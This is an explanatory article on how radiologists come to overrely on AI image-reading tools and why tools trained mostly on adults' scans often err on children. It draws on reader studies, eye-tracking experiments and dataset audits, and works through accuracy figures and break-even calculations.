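# Overreliance on AI in radiology and the lack of validation standards for children

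## How AI tools read scans and what it means to rely on one

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools for radiology are programs that analyse medical images, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, and report suspected disease to a clinician. Hospitals use them to look for problems such as broken bones, collapsed lungs, tumours and bleeding in the brain. In most of these uses a radiologist or another doctor still makes the diagnosis, so the result depends both on how often the software is right and on how the doctor uses its output. Both are less predictable when the patient is a child. Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* that developers have trained and tested most AI systems for chest imaging on adults. A doctor who has learned to trust a tool on adults may therefore have no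 basis for judging its output on a baby.

### What goes in and what comes out

A digital X-ray is a grid of brightness values, and a CT or MRI scan is a stack of such grids. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, described the usual processing steps in 2022 guidance to manufacturers. The software first prepares the image, for instance by filtering out noise or separating an organ from its surroundings. It then computes features of each region, such as its shape, and a classifier (a rule for combining features) turns them into a rating. Most recent tools use neural networks, in which training on example images produces both the features and the rule.

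An AI tool usually produces a score for the whole scan or for a region of it. Some tools show the clinician that number. Others report a finding only when the score passes a cut-off, called the operating threshold. They then put a box on the suspicious spot or overlay a heatmap, which colours the image by how strongly each area influenced the score. A tool may also outline an organ or a tumour, which lets software compute its volume. Or it may leave the image unmarked and move the scan up the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a radiologist.

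Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspected findings on an image for a human reader. FDA classes a program that marks nodules on a lung CT as a detection device, but if the program also gives the probability that each nodule is cancer, FDA classes it as a diagnostic device. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that the form of the output matters because a clinician can easily check a mark by inspecting the spot, whereas checking a diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it alone.

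### Where the tool enters the work

The FDA defines triage and notification software as software that prioritises urgent scans and passes on nothing else from its analysis. One example is Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which, according to its FDA entry as republished by the firm Innolitics, analyses adult chest X-rays for fluid around the lung or air that has escaped into the chest. It gives a result for the whole case without pointing to any part of the image. A radiologist still reads every scan, so an error mostly means a longer wait.

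A first reader produces its result before any clinician reads the scan, and that result can determine whether a clinician looks at all. The FDA gives the example of a program that identifies normal MRI scans, which nobody then reviews. Sánchez describes a working system outside radiology that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage, with no specialist checking its result. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2% of those with the damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

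Most authorised CAD devices support a decision rather than make the primary diagnosis, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, a textbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). A concurrent aid shows its output while the doctor is reading the scan. A second reader shows its output only after the doctor has finished an unaided reading, which the doctor may then revise. The doctor therefore has an independent opinion to compare with the software's, which a concurrent aid does not guarantee.

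### Measures of accuracy

Researchers measure a tool's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. For a tumour, that diagnosis may come from a biopsy. For many findings, it is the combined opinion of several radiologists, who can be wrong.

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that the tool calls positive. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that it calls negative. A doctor looking at a mark on the screen needs a different number, the positive predictive value: the share of positive calls that are correct. It depends on how common the disease is. If *p* is the share of patients who have it, then

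positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 10,000 scans at each of two hospitals, one where 1% of patients have the disease and another where 20% do.

| | 1% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with / without the disease | 100 / 9,900 | 2,000 / 8,000 |
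| Correct positive calls | 90 | 1,800 |
| False positive calls | 990 | 800 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 200 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 1,080, about 8% | 1,800 of 2,600, about 69% |

The software is identical in both hospitals. A doctor who learned in the second that most marks are right, and then reported every mark in the first, would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. A doctor could make the same mistake when moving between adults and children, because many diseases, such as lung cancer, are far rarer in one group than in the other. Even if a tool had the same sensitivity and specificity at every age, its marks would be more likely to be right in the group where the disease is more common.

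Sensitivity and specificity depend on the operating threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, measures how well the score separates diseased from healthy cases. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

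The AUC measures only ranking, so it can miss a rise in false alarms. If every score in a new group of patients drifts upward by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but more healthy patients cross the old threshold and are wrongly flagged. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on testing CAD, recommends that manufacturers who report a measure of the whole curve also report sensitivity and specificity, which give a better idea of the effect on practice.

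Outlines need a different measure, such as the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the software and an expert each outline 10 square centimetres of a tumour and agree on 8, the Dice score is 16/20, or 0.8. Another measure divides the shared area by the total area that the two outlines cover together, which gives 8/12, or 0.67. A third, which FDA also lists as a common criterion, divides the shared area by the software's area alone, so software that marked only a dot in the middle of the tumour would score a perfect 1.

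### Automation bias and justified reliance

The study of how people rely on automated advice began in aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), working with NASA's Ames Research Center, used the term "automation bias" in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a paper on cockpits and other computerised workplaces. The term refers to the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own reading or other evidence. *Automation Bias*, the same group's study of pilots of highly computerised aircraft, described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Pilots who felt accountable for how they handled the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, though the experimenters' attempt to impose accountability had no significant effect. Pilots also tended to remember expected cues that had never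 appeared.

The aviation researchers distinguished two kinds of error that also apply to radiology. In an error of omission, a radiologist misses a finding, such as a fracture, because the tool did not mark it. In an error of commission, a radiologist reports a finding that is not there because the tool marked it. For example, a child's growth plate, the band of cartilage in a growing bone, shows up on an X-ray as a dark line, and a radiologist might report it as a fracture if the tool draws a box around it.

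In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students worked at a simulated flight display and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students using it knew that it could fail and that the instruments were always right. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

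Yet the students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. Skitka's averages imply that the aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If people kept behaving the same way, it would do more harm than good once it failed on roughly one event in five. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%. Error rates from students at a simulator can't be used to estimate radiologists', but with any imperfect aid the gains must be weighed against the losses. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar split in medicine, where correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%.

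Overreliance means following a tool more often than its accuracy on the case at hand warrants, so following one that is usually right is not in itself a mistake. In the worked example, giving serious weight to a mark with a 69% chance of being correct is justified, but reporting every mark with an 8% chance is overreliance. Sánchez draws a similar line between calibrated reliance, in which clinicians form their own hypotheses and treat the output as one item of evidence, and uncalibrated reliance, in which they settle disagreements by deferring to the system. He presents these as two ends of a scale and has not measured how many clinicians are at either end. One wrong report is not enough to tell where a doctor falls on that scale, because even justified reliance on a good tool sometimes leads to an error. Researchers need many cases where the tool is wrong, read both with and without it.

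### What "validated" means

How much a doctor should rely on a tool depends on how often it fails on that doctor's patients. Developers first train the program, using a set of example images to fix its internal settings and often its threshold. In internal testing, they then run it on images they held back, which come from the same hospitals as the training images and often the same scanners. A good result shows that the program did more than memorise the training images. External validation is a harder test, in which researchers run the finished tool on scans of patients from places or groups that were not used to build it.

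The gap can be large. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and does not use images, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed how often it was wrong because they saw the alerts one patient at a time, and an error rate can only be measured across many patients.

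Testing the program alone also leaves out the doctor. In a reader study, clinicians read a fixed set of images, usually with and without AI. When the same readers see the same cases twice, FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that memory of the first reading does not affect the second. Researchers often include a higher share of diseased cases than doctors see in practice, because studying a rare disease would otherwise require a very large number of patients. FDA warns that this probably changes how readers perform. It also makes the study's positive predictive value a poor guide to practice, for the reason the two hospitals illustrate.

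"Validated" therefore always means "validated on some group of patients". The FDA asks manufacturers to draw test cases from the population the device is intended for, and to include enough cases from important subgroups. Public research collections can include very few children. In the table that Muringathuparambil and colleagues compiled, children account for under 1% of the roughly 112,000 chest X-rays in NIH ChestX-ray14 and about 3% of the 160,000 in PadChest, both widely used sets. If a tool failed on every child in such a set, its average score would barely change.

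The same researchers tested MedGemma, a general-purpose model that takes images and text. It had scored 83.84% on a 200-case benchmark, where the best radiology resident scored 77.27%. Given the chest X-ray of an infant with a great deal of fluid around the heart, the model reported a normal heart size and clear lungs. One case can't establish an error rate, but the benchmark score did not indicate that the model might fail this way.

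A tool tested on children may still work better for some children than for others. CAD4Kids, which South African clinicians and Dutch engineers developed for childhood pneumonia, reached 76% sensitivity and 80% specificity at a large hospital. Its performance varied with factors including HIV exposure.

### Which patients count as children

For medical devices, FDA's *Pediatric Medical Devices* page defines paediatric patients as those from birth through age 21. It divides them into neonates (the first 28 days), infants (29 days to under 2 years), children (2 to under 12) and adolescents (12 through 21). The upper limit is partly a convention, and FDA acknowledged in an older guidance document that experts disagree about it.

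A newborn and a 16-year-old look very different on a chest X-ray. The newborn has a heart that is wide relative to the chest and a large thymus, a gland in the upper chest that shrinks with age and that an inexperienced reader can mistake for a mass. Babies also move, lie twisted and cannot hold a breath on request. A 16-year-old can stand still and breathe in, and has a chest close to an adult's. The patients in a "paediatric" test set may be mostly teenagers, which can hide poor results in infants. For example, if a tool detects disease in 92% of 900 teenagers who have it but only 60% of 100 infants who have it, its overall sensitivity is 89%, far higher than its sensitivity in infants.

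The risk of relying on an AI tool depends on how often its output is wrong and how often readers follow it when it is. Researchers can measure how often readers follow wrong output by planting errors and comparing readings with and without the tool, on patients of any age. Testing whether the output is wrong more often for children requires children's images and a sound reference standard, but no readers. Multiplying the error rate by the rate at which readers follow errors gives the share of scans on which the tool misleads them. If a tool were wrong on 5% of adults' scans and 15% of children's, and readers followed half of its errors, it would mislead them on 2.5% of adults' scans and 7.5% of children's. Readers may follow errors at different rates in the two groups, however. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* raises the possibility that a usually reliable system, given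 an unfamiliar kind of case, will keep making confident predictions that a busy clinician does not question.

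## Why readers defer to AI and why adult-trained tools err on children

A reader might follow a wrong AI output because the AI's marks kept them from looking elsewhere on the scan, because they looked but gave the output too much weight, or because they lacked the time or confidence to overrule it. Experiments lend some support to the first two explanations, but the effects of time pressure and fear of liability remain largely untested. For breast imaging, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI can worsen automation bias, anchoring (sticking to the first information received) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), but labels its effects on several other biases as hypotheses.

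### Attention to marked and unmarked areas

A reader has to find a suspicious spot and then decide what it is. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that computer marks can interfere with both steps. A mark may draw the eye to one area and reduce the search of others, so a wrong mark can lead to a missed cancer. In one experiment, participants also called more cancers benign when a wrong mark was present, which means they had found the masses but misjudged them. The same laboratory has seen this second effect in some of its experiments but not all.

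Incomplete search is a common cause of error even without AI. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, note that radiologists never look directly at roughly a third of the chest nodules they miss in lung cancer screening. People seem to have a poor sense of which areas they have searched, so a reader who searches less of the image because of an AI mark might not notice.

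It is less clear whether marks make radiologists search less of the image. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes. The boxes imitated a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists' eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer, but they also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. In a mammography study they cite, radiologists looked at less of the breast when they used AI, though their accuracy improved. One weakness of the chest experiment is that all three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later.

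The eye-tracking analysis included only images with a correct box, so it doesn't address the concern about images where the box is missing. Twelve of the X-rays showed a nodule but had no box. One radiologist found eight of these nodules without the display and only two with it, while the other two radiologists did slightly better with it. Twelve images are too few to establish how often this happens, but the radiologist who did worse with the display also agreed with it most often, on about 95% of all the images.

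When a disease is rare, readers may be more likely to accept an AI result with no marks. *The message matters* reports that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears, and *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that typically under 1% of screening mammograms show cancer. A reader who already expects to find nothing has another reason to stop looking when the AI marks nothing. This would matter for the many serious diseases that are rare in children, though neither paper tested it in children.

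The lack of an alert can also mean that nobody ran the software. *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*, an American College of Radiology (ACR) article (Sammer, 2022), relays accounts from hospitals that treated both adults and children but ran their triage software only on the adults. In at least a couple of instances, staff saw no alert on a child's scan and assumed that the AI had found nothing wrong. These accounts are anecdotal and don't show how common the mistake is, but it could happen even if the software were perfect.

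### Too much weight on the AI's opinion

A reader can examine the whole scan and still give the AI's opinion too much weight. Conti and colleagues illustrate this anchoring with a hypothetical case. A radiologist worries about faint spikes at the edge of a breast lesion, but drops the concern because the AI tool gives the lesion a low cancer score. A biopsy later finds invasive cancer.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* comes closer to isolating this effect, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a larger fall of 9.6 points among students. Because they had already answered unaided, a narrowed first search can't explain why they abandoned correct answers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on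 time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI's false marks also made inexperienced readers much less likely to call a scan normal, but very experienced readers called the same share normal with and without the marks. Inexperienced readers may defer more because they are less confident in their own opinion.

A more subtle error is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 10% of a group of patients have pneumonia, and that a hazy patch on the X-ray is four times as common in those who have it as in those who do not. A radiologist who sees the patch should raise the estimate from 10% to about 31% (odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9). If the tool then flags the patch and the radiologist treats the flag as separate evidence of equal strength, the estimate rises to 64% (16 to 9). But if the tool was responding only to the same patch, the flag adds no information and the estimate should stay at about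 31%. That readers combine opinions this way is a hypothesis, and the experiments on wrong advice do not distinguish this error from simple trust in the software.

Readers don't always defer to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined second readers who saw a first opinion from either a colleague or an AI tool. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Accuracy was still lower overall when the AI gave the first opinion (80.8% against 85.0%), because the tool raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject useful automated advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.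 Conti and colleagues suggest that a few early errors by a tool can cause it. A radiologist who has watched a tool fail on several infants might therefore start to ignore it, even when it is right.

### Time pressure and liability

Hurried readers might plausibly accept an AI output unchecked because checking takes time, but the evidence is indirect. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the mean time to double-read a mammogram from 21 seconds to 13, while sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. The faster reading might have caused the lost sensitivity, or readers might have dismissed more findings because of the AI, which would also have saved time. Matsumoto and colleagues found instead that boxes slowed reading by 4.9 seconds per image. Testing the effect of time pressure itself would require giving the same readers the same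 scans under different time limits, which neither study did.

Liability might also discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. When a radiologist dismisses a spot the software flagged, the flag stays on record and could look damning if the patient turns out to have cancer. Reporting a false mark usually leads to another test for the patient, which is less likely to result in a lawsuit. Conti and colleagues describe similar pressure in breast imaging, where the fear of missing a cancer leads to unnecessary recalls and biopsies, but they expect AI to relieve it by offering an objective second opinion.

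Fear of liability would mostly produce errors of commission, because a radiologist who reports a fracture that the tool left unmarked is in little legal danger. Inattention or misplaced trust is therefore a more likely explanation than fear for why the radiologist in the eye-tracking experiment missed unmarked nodules.

### How a child's body can mislead an adult-trained tool

These explanations apply to patients of any age, but the tool's accuracy often depends on age. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies that tested unmodified adult tools on children's images. All but two reported worse performance, and the results were worst for children aged 2 or younger. The reviewers attribute much of the decline to differences in anatomy and disease. That is mostly an inference, since they also note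 that the vast majority of AI models lose accuracy on images from new places, whatever the patients' age.

The heart provides the clearest test of an anatomical cause. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by comparing its width with that of the chest, and healthy children have a higher ratio than adults. A tool that calls a heart enlarged when it takes up more than half the width of the chest would wrongly flag a healthy infant whose heart takes up 55%. The threshold would cause this error even if the tool measured the heart perfectly.

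In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to detect enlarged hearts using four chest X-ray collections made up mainly of adults. They set each network's threshold on images from its own collection, then ran it on X-rays of healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a Vietnamese hospital. Every network raised more false alarms for younger children. The correlation between age and the false-alarm rate was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfectly straight decline. Healthy adults showed no consistent trend with age. Adjusting the contrast of the children's images to match the adults' did not solve the problem.

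Because all the children came from one hospital, differences between hospitals cannot easily explain the trend among them. However, Erdman and colleagues included only healthy patients, so their result doesn't show how many enlarged hearts the networks would miss. It also doesn't separate the effect of the heart from that of the thymus, which can widen the same shadow in the youngest children.

Muringathuparambil and colleagues suggest that adult-trained models may mishandle the thymus, though they did not test this. The expected error is that the tool marks a normal thymus as a mass, a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) or an enlarged heart. An inexperienced reader who had made the same mistake might take the tool's mark as confirmation. A doctor who has learned to ignore marks on the thymus might also ignore one on a real tumour in the same place.

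Growth plates pose a similar problem, because a tool trained on adults may have learned to treat any dark line across a bone as a fracture. Raising the detection threshold to prevent these false marks could make the tool miss real fractures through or near the plate. None of the 20 studies in Laborie and colleagues' review tested a tool for fractures of the arms or legs, so its evidence leaves this a hypothesis. The review does describe a similar error in the spine. Growing children often have slightly wedge-shaped vertebrae, and software that measures lost vertebral height can mistake this normal shape for a mild fracture.

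Some tools outline the organs before checking for disease, so differences in body shape can cause errors at that first step. An infant's lungs look more triangular on an X-ray than an adult's, and the diaphragm sits higher. If a tool draws the lung outline too small, it may exclude the area with pneumonia and miss it. A tool that divides heart width by chest width would also get the wrong ratio from a misplaced outline.

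On CT, fat appears darker than organs, which helps show where one organ ends and the next begins. Children often have less fat, so a tool may cut an outline short or run two organs together. Thibodeau-Antonacci and colleagues, whose work Laborie and colleagues review, tested a commercial outlining tool on children due to receive radiotherapy to the brain and spine. It often missed the lower oesophagus and part of the kidneys. They noted that age-related changes in the fat around organs can affect detection, but did not isolate fat as the cause. An outline that omits part of a kidney could lead radiotherapy planning software to underestimate the dose to that kidney.

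Small findings are easier to miss. In a study by Hardie and colleagues, also in the review, lung nodules averaged 5.4 mm across in children and 11.0 mm in adults. A round 5.4 mm nodule has about an eighth of the volume of an 11.0 mm one, and on a CT scan with 3 mm slices it appears on about two slices instead of four. Developers may also program a tool to ignore anything below a minimum size, so it will always miss findings smaller than that. When Salman and colleagues excluded nodules too small for the commercial tool they were testing, its sensitivity in adolescents improved but remained well below that reported for adults in most studies. Size therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

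### Different diseases, doses and positions

A tool can't detect a disease its developers never trained it to find. Sammer gives two examples, both causes of vomiting in children that radiologists do not see in adults: pyloric stenosis, a narrowing of the stomach's outlet, and ileocolic intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another. The tool would mark neither, and a reader reassured by the empty display could make an error of omission.

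When a disease is rarer in children than in adults, a larger share of a tool's marks are wrong in children, and the score it displays can also mislead. Suppose 20% of the adults in a hospital have a disease, and a score of 50% correctly means an adult has a one-in-two chance of having it. The scan has raised the odds fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. If only 2% of children have the disease, the same evidence raises a child's odds from 1:49 to 4:49, a probability of about 8%. The tool would still display 50%, so a threshold chosen for adults could be too low for children.

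Disease frequency changes with age even among adults. In MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from Boston, 63% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 are labeled "no finding", compared with 23% of those from patients over 80, according to *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022).

Hospitals also often scan children at a lower dose because children are more sensitive to radiation. A lower dose tends to make the image grainier and reduce its contrast, and the grain could hide a small nodule or look like one. The evidence for this is weak so far. In another experiment that Laborie and colleagues review, Salman and colleagues simulated doses down to a quarter of the original on CT scans of 30 adolescents. The tool found only 24% to 27% of the nodules at any dose, with no significant difference between doses. Because it already missed about three-quarters of the nodules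 at the original dose, it had little sensitivity left to lose, and a better tool might still do worse at a low dose.

Movement blurs the edges that a tool relies on. If a child has not breathed in fully, the lungs look smaller and whiter, which could produce a false mark for pneumonia. Small children often lie on their backs for X-rays. In that position, air that has escaped around the lung rises to the front of the chest and fluid spreads out behind the lung, so a tool that has learned where they collect in a standing adult may miss them. Muringathuparambil and colleagues describe one case in which MedGemma, the general-purpose model that overlooked fluid around an infant's heart, identified an object stuck in a patient's oesophagus on an upright X-ray but missed it when the patient was lying down and turned. The model also reported implausible findings that the image did not support.

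A tool can fail on a poorly positioned patient of any age. Chen and colleagues, whose study is described in Laborie and colleagues' review, tested software that outlines organs in the head and neck on adults and on 26 children, and found no significant difference between the two groups. But when patients lay face down or turned to the side, the Dice score for some organs fell as low as 0 to 0.1, in adults as well as children. Where awkward positions cause the errors, a tool may do worse on children simply because they lie awkwardly more often.

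### How few children the public datasets contain

A neural network could learn a child's normal anatomy from enough examples, but the large public collections of chest X-rays include very few children. The table compares Muringathuparambil and colleagues' figures for the share of children in these collections with age data from other papers.

| Dataset | Children, as compiled by Muringathuparambil and colleagues | Age data from other papers |
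|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | Under 1% | 31.8% under 40 |
| CheXpert | Under 2% | Youngest age group starts at 18 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Under 1% | Youngest age group starts at 18 |
| PadChest | About 3% | Ages 0 to 105; 6.3% under 40 |

The age groups that *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* lists for CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR start at 18 and add up to 100% of the patients, so they include no children. PadChest does include children, and the dataset's own paper, *PadChest* (2019), gives an age range of 0 to 105 and a median of 62. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people under 40 make up 6.3% of the dataset, so a figure of 3% for children is possible but would make them nearly half of that group. The same paper reports that 31.8% of ChestX-ray14 is under 40, but that age group is too broad to confirm or refute the claim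 that children make up under 1%. Erdman and colleagues found that the children in ChestX-ray14 and PadChest are mostly older, with almost no infants.

Children are similarly underrepresented in datasets for other types of scan. Erdman and colleagues reviewed 180 public imaging datasets and found usable age information for 117. People aged 17 or younger made up 4,558 of the 489,743 patients in those datasets, or 0.9%, but children accounted for 4% of imaging examinations in seven US health systems in 2016. The datasets held 47 adult X-rays for every X-ray of a child, and about 300 adult CT or MRI images for every one of a child. The X-ray ratio understates the shortage in chest imaging, because 70% of the children's X-rays were hand images from a single collection for estimating bone age.

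Having few children in a dataset distorts training as well as test scores, because training usually aims to reduce the average error. If children make up 1% of the images, cutting their error rate by 30 percentage points lowers the average by only 0.3 points. Cutting the adult error rate by 0.4 points lowers it slightly more. Developers can counter this by giving children's images extra weight, but only if they know which images show children. Erdman and colleagues found 16 datasets that reused images from older public ones. Eight of them left out patients' ages that the originals had included.

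Some image collections are dedicated to children. *PediCXR* (2022) describes what its developers believed was the largest public set of children's chest X-rays with radiologists' annotations for both training and testing. Erdman and colleagues used it, under an earlier name, for their heart experiment. Its developers also note that radiologists reading children's chest X-rays agree poorly with one another and with their own earlier readings. More images would therefore not be enough without a dependable reference standard. Companies may also train commercial tools on private images, so the public collections can't show how many children were in a particular product's training data.

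### When an aid does more harm than good

Multiplying a tool's error rate by the rate at which readers follow its errors leaves out the cases where the tool helps them. A fuller calculation includes both. Let *p* be the tool's sensitivity, *a* the reader's sensitivity when the tool marks the disease, and *b* the reader's sensitivity when the tool misses it. Then

reader's sensitivity with AI = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

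Suppose that readers without AI find 71% of cases, and that this falls to 39% when the tool misses the disease, two figures that come from an experiment with wrong AI advice. Assume also that they find 90% of the cases the tool marks. A tool with 90% sensitivity would then help them. With 39%, which Laborie and colleagues report for a commercial lung-nodule tool in adolescents, it would do harm. (It is a coincidence that this figure equals *b*.)

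| Tool's sensitivity (*p*) | Cases found with AI, of 100 | Cases found without AI, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 85 | 71 |
| 0.63 | 71 | 71 |
| 0.39 | 59 | 71 |

The break-even point is where sensitivity with AI equals unaided sensitivity, *u*. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*u* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*) = (0.71 − 0.39) / (0.90 − 0.39) ≈ 0.63.

An AI tool that helps radiologists diagnose adults can become harmful when they rely on it in the same way for children. A radiologist could learn to trust the tool on adults, where it adds 14 correct diagnoses per 100 cases, and then lose 12 per 100 by trusting it equally on children.

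The break-even point depends heavily on how far readers defer. If readers found 60% of the cases the tool missed, instead of 39%, it would drop to about 0.37, and even the poor tool would not lower their sensitivity. If they still found 71% of those cases, no tool that helped with the cases it marked could lower their sensitivity. If they found only 80% of the marked cases, however, the tool would need a sensitivity of about 0.78 to break even.

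These numbers are illustrative. The 90% figures are assumptions, and the others come from different studies, with different readers, patients and diseases. The calculation also assumes that unaided readers would find 71% of both the cases the tool marks and the cases it misses. In practice, a faint nodule may be hard for both the tool and the reader to detect. Unaided readers would then find fewer of the cases the tool misses, and a drop to 39% measured on easier cases might not apply to them.

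The formula also leaves out healthy patients. A tool sensitive enough to pass the break-even point could still do harm if it raised many false alarms in infants, as the networks that Erdman and colleagues trained did, and readers accepted those alarms.

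## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

A good AI tool makes errors too rarely for researchers to wait for them, so they deliberately mix wrong advice with correct advice, or collect scans that a real tool has already gotten wrong. Some well-known experiments include no readings without AI, which makes their results easy to misinterpret.

### Right advice compared with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and much-cited experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They gave each one a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step. An on-screen system suggested a category for every mammogram and could display a heatmap (pictured in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*). The system was a simulation,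 but the radiologists believed it was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The table combines the results with each group's size and experience, which come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
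|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap of 60 percentage points in the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The results don't separate the two effects because nobody read the mammograms without the system, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged. If these radiologists would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right advice raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 30. If they would have rated only 25% correctly, almost the whole gap was the benefit of right advice.

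The radiologists were poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The simulated AI was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. The figures in the table imply that, on those 40, the inexperienced group was right on about 62%, the moderately experienced on 64% and the very experienced on 71%. Only the very experienced group did as well as someone who copied every suggestion. The other two groups misread a fifth of the mammograms where the suggestion was right and at least three-quarters of those where it was wrong.

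Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send a healthy woman for more tests. On the researchers' measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the more experienced groups. Their low opinion of their own skill may partly explain this. They typically rated it at two out of ten, and the AI's accuracy at nine.

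Wrong advice from a person can do similar damage. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labelled as AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Accuracy was higher with right advice than with wrong advice, by about 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the other doctors. Again, nobody read the X-rays without advice.

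Gaube and colleagues also suggest that some doctors are consistently susceptible to wrong advice, because 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong and another 28% never did. But each radiologist received wrong advice only twice. If they had all had the same 50% chance of a wrong diagnosis each time, 25% would have been wrong both times and 25% right both times. The observed results are close to this, so they provide little evidence that some doctors are consistently more susceptible than others.

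In a simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (October 2026) gave 20 radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT had written the cases, and two radiologists had checked them. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable AI estimate of the risk of cancer and one with an estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw one version of each case, and half of all the estimates were wrong.

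Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was reasonable and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The accuracy of fourth- and fifth-year residents, who had all completed a period of training in breast imaging, hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%). When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents who had put the case in the right category still followed the AI to the wrong plan 19.4% of the time.

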